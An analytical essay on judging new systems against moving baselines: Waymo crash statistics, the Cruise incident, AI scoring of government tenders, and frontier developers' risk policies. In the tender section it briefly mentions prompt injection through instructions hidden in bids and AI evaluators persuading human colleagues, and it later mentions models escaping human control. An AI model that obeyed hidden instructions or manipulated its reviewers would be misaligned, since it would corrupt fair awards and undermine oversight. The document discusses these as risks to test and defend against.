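The benchmark is less certain than these intervals suggest, but plausible changes to it don't reverse the result. Without any correction for unreported injuries, the reduction would still be about 74%. The serious injury count may be slightly low, because Waymo leaves a crash's status as unknown until it obtains the police report.

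Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's percentage reduction relative to the benchmark in each city therefore depends mostly on how dangerous the human drivers there are, or how fully police record their crashes.

Some kinds of injury crash have almost disappeared.

| Injury crashes by type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
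|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the remaining crashes, and other drivers probably cause most of them. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo cars hit the car in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower than that of human drivers, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. A higher rate could have been a sign that the robotaxis braked too abruptly.

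Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because there is nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This shows that empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

Fewer crashes per mile don't guarantee fewer crashes in total, since robotaxis could add traffic. At 18% of the human injury rate, a robotaxi that replaces a private car would have to drive about 5.6 times as far to cancel the benefit, counting its empty trips between passengers. But a robotaxi that replaces a train journey takes no human driver off the road, so it adds some risk.

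### Insurance claims as a second baseline

Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, compared liability claims instead of police reports. People file these claims to get compensation from whoever was responsible, so a claim is better evidence of fault than a crash count, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone called the police. Four of the study's six authors are also listed as Waymo staff on Kusano and colleagues' paper, so the study isn't an independent check on the company.

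*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Swiss Re also used a harder baseline of only people driving newer cars, many of which brake automatically or warn the driver of danger. Compared with that group, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

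These figures imply that people in the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Modern safety equipment helps, but it explains only a small part of Waymo's lead. The newer cars dated from 2018 to 2021, so someone choosing between a robotaxi and a new car in late 2026 would want a comparison with current models.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

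Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, but this is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so at the human rate Waymo would have had about one. Even if Waymo was no safer, there was a one in three chance of seeing none.

At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in the 271 million miles that Waymo had covered by June 2026. Waymo doesn't yet publish deaths separately and says it has too few miles for a reliable comparison. If its cars were half as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, Waymo would need roughly a billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that difference.

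Waymo points to its record on serious injuries, a category that includes deaths. It also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation included only crashes that people caused, so it can't be used to detect deaths that only a robotaxi would cause.

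### Comparison with better drivers

The Streetsblog USA headline "Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar" (2026) makes a common criticism of the human benchmark. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't by itself make a robotaxi safe. They consider it fair to compare robotaxis with either how people actually drive or how well a person could drive.

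Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average driver shows how they change the present level of safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It has compared its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard, but this doesn't give a crash rate. To match Waymo's results, sober, attentive drivers would need fewer than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes, including those that other people cause. Some drivers may manage that, but sobriety alone seems unlikely to be enough, since a sober driver can still be hit by a drunk one.

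The evidence on professional drivers is much less favourable to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco. The Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars had 14.1, only 9% fewer. But it isn't clear how small a crash Uber drivers had to report, the Uber figures came from 2020, and Waymo had driven under a million miles in the comparison. Most of these crashes were probably minor, so the result doesn't contradict the large reduction in injuries, but it leaves open whether Waymo is much safer than a good taxi driver.

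The right baseline depends on the decision. A city that expects robotaxis to replace ordinary drivers can reasonably compare them with the average human driver. If they will mostly replace taxis, it should compare them with taxi drivers. The best practicable alternative to robotaxis might be safer streets or lower speed limits, though a city could adopt those alongside robotaxis.

### The Cruise crash

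In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath for about 20 feet and causing further injury. California withdrew Cruise's permission to operate, and General Motors took the cars off the road everywhere. About a year later, General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

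Lehner and Yeo use the crash to illustrate a *counterfactual miss*, a bad outcome that would not have happened if a person had made the decision. A *counterfactual hit* is a good outcome that a person would not have achieved. They count the dragging as a miss because a human driver would not have made that mistake, but they exclude the first impact because a human driver caused it.

They explain why one miss can outweigh many hits for the organisation that deploys a system. The effect of misses on the organisation depends on how often they happen, how likely people are to notice them, and how much blame follows. Their example is an invented radiology department that notices most of the AI's extra mistakes but hardly any of the extra cancers it finds. They also assume that a discovered mistake brings six times as much blame as a discovered success brings credit. Under these assumptions, the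 expected blame for missed cancers is about 190 times the expected credit for cancers found.

Automation's benefits are harder to see than its harms, and this imbalance is even greater for robotaxis. A doctor can sometimes identify the patient whose cancer the software found, but nobody investigates a taxi ride that ended safely. According to Waymo's figures, its cars have prevented about 841 injury crashes, and hardly any of the people spared could know it.

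This explains much about how companies behave, but Cruise is not an ideal example. Lehner and Yeo say that its cars had a much better record than human drivers, citing a report from the week before the crash that found 65% fewer crashes. But that report used the ride-hailing benchmark, which probably counted harmless bumps against human drivers. Cruise's driverless cars had about 60 crashes per million miles in Chen and Shladover's figures, roughly four times the rate for Uber drivers. So Cruise may not have had a better average record for one terrible crash to outweigh.

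Cruise also failed to report the crash fully, according to a 2024 NHTSA announcement that Teoh and colleagues cite. Regulators can't calculate robotaxi crash rates without companies' reports, so they had grounds to act against Cruise apart from any exaggerated fear of unfamiliar accidents.

### Whether new kinds of harm are worse

Jonathan Adkins, who runs the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge robotaxis on millions of miles of data and not overreact to "a single viral video". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he adds that people expect robotaxis to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The moral argument behind this is strong, because an injury caused by a drunk driver is as bad as the same injury caused by a robotaxi. If regulators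 keep safer cars off the road because their rare failures look strange, more people will get hurt.

Even if all 183 of Waymo's injury crashes were of kinds no human driver would have caused, which is certainly too pessimistic, they would have replaced 1,024 familiar ones. Someone would have to consider each new crash more than 5.6 times as bad as a familiar one to prefer the human drivers.

There are better reasons to take new kinds of harm seriously. One driver's mistake is little evidence of how other drivers will behave, but every car in a fleet runs similar software, so the same situation could produce the same failure again. The dragging showed that Cruise's cars could start moving with a person underneath, a danger that the company's crash rate had not revealed. The people harmed, including pedestrians who never agreed to take part, may also be different from those who benefit, as with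 the treatment that saved more patients from a disease but killed some who would have recovered without it.

The risk that the failure will recur is a reason to stop the cars until engineers have found and repaired the fault, but it doesn't justify treating the victim's injuries as worse than the same injuries from an ordinary crash, or banning the cars permanently after a successful repair. Even a temporary ban has a drawback, because it sends people back to human drivers, so it should last longer only if the failure is severe or likely to recur.

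The same question came up in 2026, when a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. To decide whether this was a counterfactual miss, investigators would need to estimate whether a human driver would have seen the child sooner or been driving more slowly. The answer could depend on whether they compare the car with an average driver or with a careful one who slows down near schools.

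CBT News, which covers the car trade, also mentions several recent Waymo recalls. Waymo's overall crash rate is a poor way to detect the faults that lead to recalls, because it combines all the software versions the company has used. If an update doubled the injury rate for 5 million miles, it would add only three or four crashes to the total of 183. Waymo could make such faults easier to notice by publishing crash rates for each major version, though a new version would need many miles before its rate was reliable.

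## Tender evaluation: comparing processes without known right answers

A government that awards a contract may never learn whether it chose the right bidder, whereas a robotaxi crash is easy to recognise as a failure. Officials score the bids, or tenders, on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. Poor work by the winner may come to light only years later, and nobody sees how the losers would have done, which is the selective labels problem again. Old scores can't serve as the right answers, because they record only what earlier evaluators thought.

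Two overlapping teams at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have tried to judge AI evaluators under these conditions. One team found that pairs of evaluators were about as consistent with an AI member as without one. It concluded that an agency could safely adopt the AI, but the evidence supports a much weaker claim.

### What MARIA measures

Chen and colleagues say the ground truth may be missing because it is unknowable, delayed, too expensive to establish, or withheld. It is withheld when an organisation could collect it but prefers not to. Withholding does little to justify a weak comparison, because the organisation could start recording how accurate its reviewers are.

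Their method, MARIA (marginal risk assessment without ground truth), compares the old and new processes on three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it compares | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | How stable the answers are when someone repeats or rewords a case | Repeated runs on the same cases, and reworded copies that keep the meaning |
| Capability | How well and how efficiently each process does the task | Benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, time and cost, all on comparable tasks |
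| Interaction dominance | Which system does better when the two compete in a game | Many automatically scored matches between systems that have not learned from each other |

Predictability takes the least human effort to measure because a computer can do all of it. Capability is harder to interpret because a high benchmark score can count for or against the AI. MARIA treats agreement with human reviewers as a sign of quality, but it also assumes that a more capable system could do more harm if nobody controls it.

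The games include persuasion duels, in which each system tries to change the other's beliefs. It's unclear what winning a duel would show about scoring bids, and an AI that could talk its human colleague into a wrong score would be a hazard.

Under MARIA, one process is better than another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the evaluator should call them incomparable and say what further tests could settle the matter. Chen and colleagues tried part of the method, without the games, on an organisation where two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. A third person joins if the weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. When an AI replaced one of the two scorers, it agreed with the human reviewer less than two people generally agreed with each other. It was also slightly more sensitive to rewording,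 and its scores shifted in ways that may favour large vendors. But it saved time, so the two processes are incomparable under MARIA's rule, which seems right.

### Two hundred synthetic tenders

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reaches a more confident conclusion about a similar system. Its AI evaluator used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which received each bid and the scoring criteria. The researchers did not train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with people merely by copying them.

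The researchers prepared 200 synthetic tenders, which were assessed by pairs of people and by pairs of one person and the AI. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%, a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points. The researchers had set a limit of 5%. They concluded that the AI-based process "can be safely adopted" alongside the human one or as a partial replacement for it.

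A difference of 0.2 percentage points across 200 tenders is less than half a tender, so the rates are presumably averages over several criteria or runs. If they were simple shares of the 200 tenders, chance alone could move the difference by about 3 points either way. The result gives no reason to think that the mixed pairs are *more* consistent.

The 5% limit is also ambiguous. The paper defines it as a limit on the difference between the two processes, but then compares it with the mixed pairs' rate of 2.8%. A non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points on the difference would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%. A 5% limit on the rate itself is stricter, but an observed rate of 2.8% in 200 tenders would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The researchers report 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, but they don't give the interval.

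### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Even a precise result would show only that the evaluators agree, and two evaluators can agree because they make the same mistake. If every decision is simply right or wrong, then:

disagreement rate = error rate of A + error rate of B − 2 × rate at which both are wrong

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tenders, each evaluator is wrong on 100, and a third evaluator looks only at the tenders on which the first two disagree. If two people make their mistakes independently, they are both wrong on about 10 tenders and disagree on about 180. If a person and an AI are both impressed by the same kind of polished writing, they might both be wrong on 60 and disagree on only 80. The person and the AI disagree less than half as often as the two people, but six times as many mistakes go unnoticed.

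The same reasoning also gives MARIA some support, because rare disagreement between people limits the marginal risk even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose the study's 3.0% means that two people reached different yes-or-no decisions on 30 of every 1,000 tenders. The second person can then have caught at most 30 of the first person's mistakes, so replacing the second person with an AI can add at most 30 unnoticed mistakes per 1,000 tenders, however often people are wrong. Thirty bad awards in 1,000 could still be expensive, and the limit applies only to tenders like those in the test.

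Agreement may mean less in ordinary use than it did in the test. The two evaluators worked independently during the study, but the pilot system is supposed to give the remaining human its assessments and justifications. Someone who reads the AI's reasons before scoring a bid will probably agree with it more often. If the agency then reports that inconsistency has fallen further, the drop may reflect deference to the AI.

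Repeating the test doesn't reveal a stable bias either. An AI that always gives long bids an extra point scores very well on self-consistency. Human evaluators have different biases, so a small firm that one official undervalues may do better with the next. If a government uses one model for all its tenders, the same firm could lose every time.

Synthetic tenders also leave out bidders who adapt. Once companies know that an AI scores their bids, they can learn which phrases raise their scores, or hide instructions to the AI in the document (prompt injection, which Chen and colleagues list as a new risk). The remaining human evaluator gives some protection, because a manipulated score would often differ from the human one and bring in a third person. A process that used only an AI would lack that protection. Bidders can also flatter or bribe people, so a fair test would measure how easily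 they can corrupt each process.

The researchers could have learned more from the same 200 tenders by planting faults in them, such as a missing certificate, a price that doesn't add up or a hidden instruction. They would then have known some of the right answers, just as the Princeton team knew that every caller who asked for a SIM swap was an impostor. Planted faults can show which pair misses more of the errors that everyone agrees are errors, though not which bid offers the best value.

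### A decision without the right answers

The best defence of MARIA is that an agency has to choose an evaluation process anyway. Chen and colleagues point out that the human process was never shown to be correct, and that people may resist any attempt to test it. Requiring proof of accuracy only for the AI would leave the old process in place by default, however bad it was. To use their example, having three experts spend five hours on every document would cost too much, so they suggest saving such checks for critical cases.

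This is a good reason to compare the processes, but it doesn't strengthen the comparison. MARIA's tender example assumes that the human process carries tolerable risk and that the AI brings no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. Those are two of the main things an agency would want to find out. The 200 tenders support a limited trial with a human evaluator on every bid and expert checks on a random sample. The sample would need to include bids on which the pair agreed, because checking only disagreements would miss every shared mistake.

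### Five small steps

An agency that accepts the AI will later have to decide whether to accept its successor. Suppose it allows each new system to be up to 10% riskier than the one it replaces, and each is exactly 10% riskier. After five replacements, the risk is 61% above that of the original process (1.1⁵ = 1.61). If the agency had compared each system with the original process, it would have rejected the second, which was 21% riskier.

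In the tender study, five updates that each raised inconsistency by a tenth would take it from 3.0% to 4.8%, still under the 5% limit, and a sixth would exceed it. The agency would be unlikely to notice any single rise, because it would need about 53,000 tenders for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 3.0% to 3.3%. For updated systems, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* suggests showing "no statistically significant degradation compared to prior version" and keeping safety indicators within limits declared in advance. With small tests, only the limits offer much protection. The paper also warns that outside suppliers may update a language model without the agency's control, so the risk can change even when the agency has replaced nothing.

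*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated this problem, which it calls "bio-creep". An imaginary manufacturer submitted a series of updates, each worse on one measure of performance by half of a set tolerance and better on another by a quarter of it. The two measures swapped roles with each update, so every two updates left the software worse on both, and after eight it was worse on both by the full tolerance. An approval policy that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently let this happen. Policies that compared it with all earlier approved versions kept the decline under control. A manufacturer could cause this decline without bad intentions, since it might just be trying to make its software simpler or cheaper.

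### Frontier AI developers and their rivals

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models use marginal risk to decide how many precautions a model needs against catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. But they don't agree on a baseline. Williams and colleagues collected the relevant passages from policies in force in October 2025.

| Company | What it may compare its model with |
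|---|---|
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including models that anyone can download |
| Meta | A world without this particular model |
| Google DeepMind | Similar public models with weaker security |
| OpenAI | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | A rival that passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |

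Meta's test is more lenient than it may look, because a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. If three companies release equally dangerous models, each can say that the catastrophe would have been possible anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could claim that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all the operators liable.

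OpenAI's policy has more protections. The company says it would lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. That would prevent a race all the way to the bottom, but standards could still fall a long way if every company stayed just above the weakest one.

The claim that matching a rival adds little risk also depends on the kind of harm. It is most plausible for misuse by a terrorist who already knows about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. It is much less plausible for accidents, which increase with the number of users, or for models that escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second model with the same chance nearly doubles the risk that at least one escapes.

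*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes an even worse version, in which companies also count the models they expect from rivals. Each company could then behave recklessly because it predicts that the others will. The paper still favors using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

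Alaga and Chen's 2025 paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divides baselines into two groups. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves with every release. Developers often don't say clearly which they use. Alaga and Chen warn that total risk can climb unnoticed when developers shift towards post-AI baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this growth could be exponential, as in the tender example. It warns especially about models that anyone can download, because a company can't withdraw them after a mistake.

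*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses a moving baseline for downloadable models. It recommends the most intensive testing for those that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them. A model that needed outside audits one year could therefore qualify for "simplified evaluation" two years later with the same abilities. That is reasonable if criminals already have something better, but closed models may have safeguards that the downloadable one lacks.

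### Freezing the baseline

One remedy is to compare every new system with the same original process. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this for AI misuse. It uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment to estimate how likely each step of an attack would be without language models, then estimates how much the models add. This works less well for loss of control over an AI, because that risk has no earlier version without AI to measure.

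The other remedy is a fixed standard, such as a maximum probability of a catastrophe per year. It can't drift, but it requires estimating absolute risk, which Chen and colleagues designed MARIA to avoid. A frozen baseline is more practical for an agency that can only compare processes.

One of developers' objections to freezing the baseline appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body. The report acknowledges that moving baselines can cause "risk creep", but says that static ones could handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. This argument is more about competition than risk. It may justify asking governments to hold every developer to the same standard, but it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable.

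The stronger objection is that an old baseline may reflect conditions that no longer exist. Attackers in 2026 have tools that they lacked in 2023, and so do defenders. A developer that compares a new model with a 2023 baseline may blame the model for dangers that would exist even if it were never released. In public procurement, companies may now use AI to write their bids, and evaluators who have relied on AI for years may have lost some of their skill, as may have happened to some doctors who perform colonoscopies. The earlier 3.0% figure for human pairs is therefore weak evidence of how two people would do today.

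A developer can report comparisons with both a frozen baseline and a current one, to show how far total risk has moved and how much this release contributes. Anthropic seems to have moved in this direction. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, but it also provides for regular risk reports. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports should be candid about absolute risk even when a model adds little to what rivals already offer. Alaga and Chen recommend similar openness, and add that developers should prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That may require developers to act together, since each company's contribution could still be small.

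A procurement agency could combine the two baselines quite cheaply. It would keep the original tenders and their human scores, and have every new version of the AI assess those tenders. Each year it would also ask pairs of people to score some recent bids without AI. If a new version does worse on the old tenders than earlier versions did, the system has deteriorated. If it does just as well on the old tenders but disagrees more with people on the recent bids, the more likely cause is a change in the bids or in the people.
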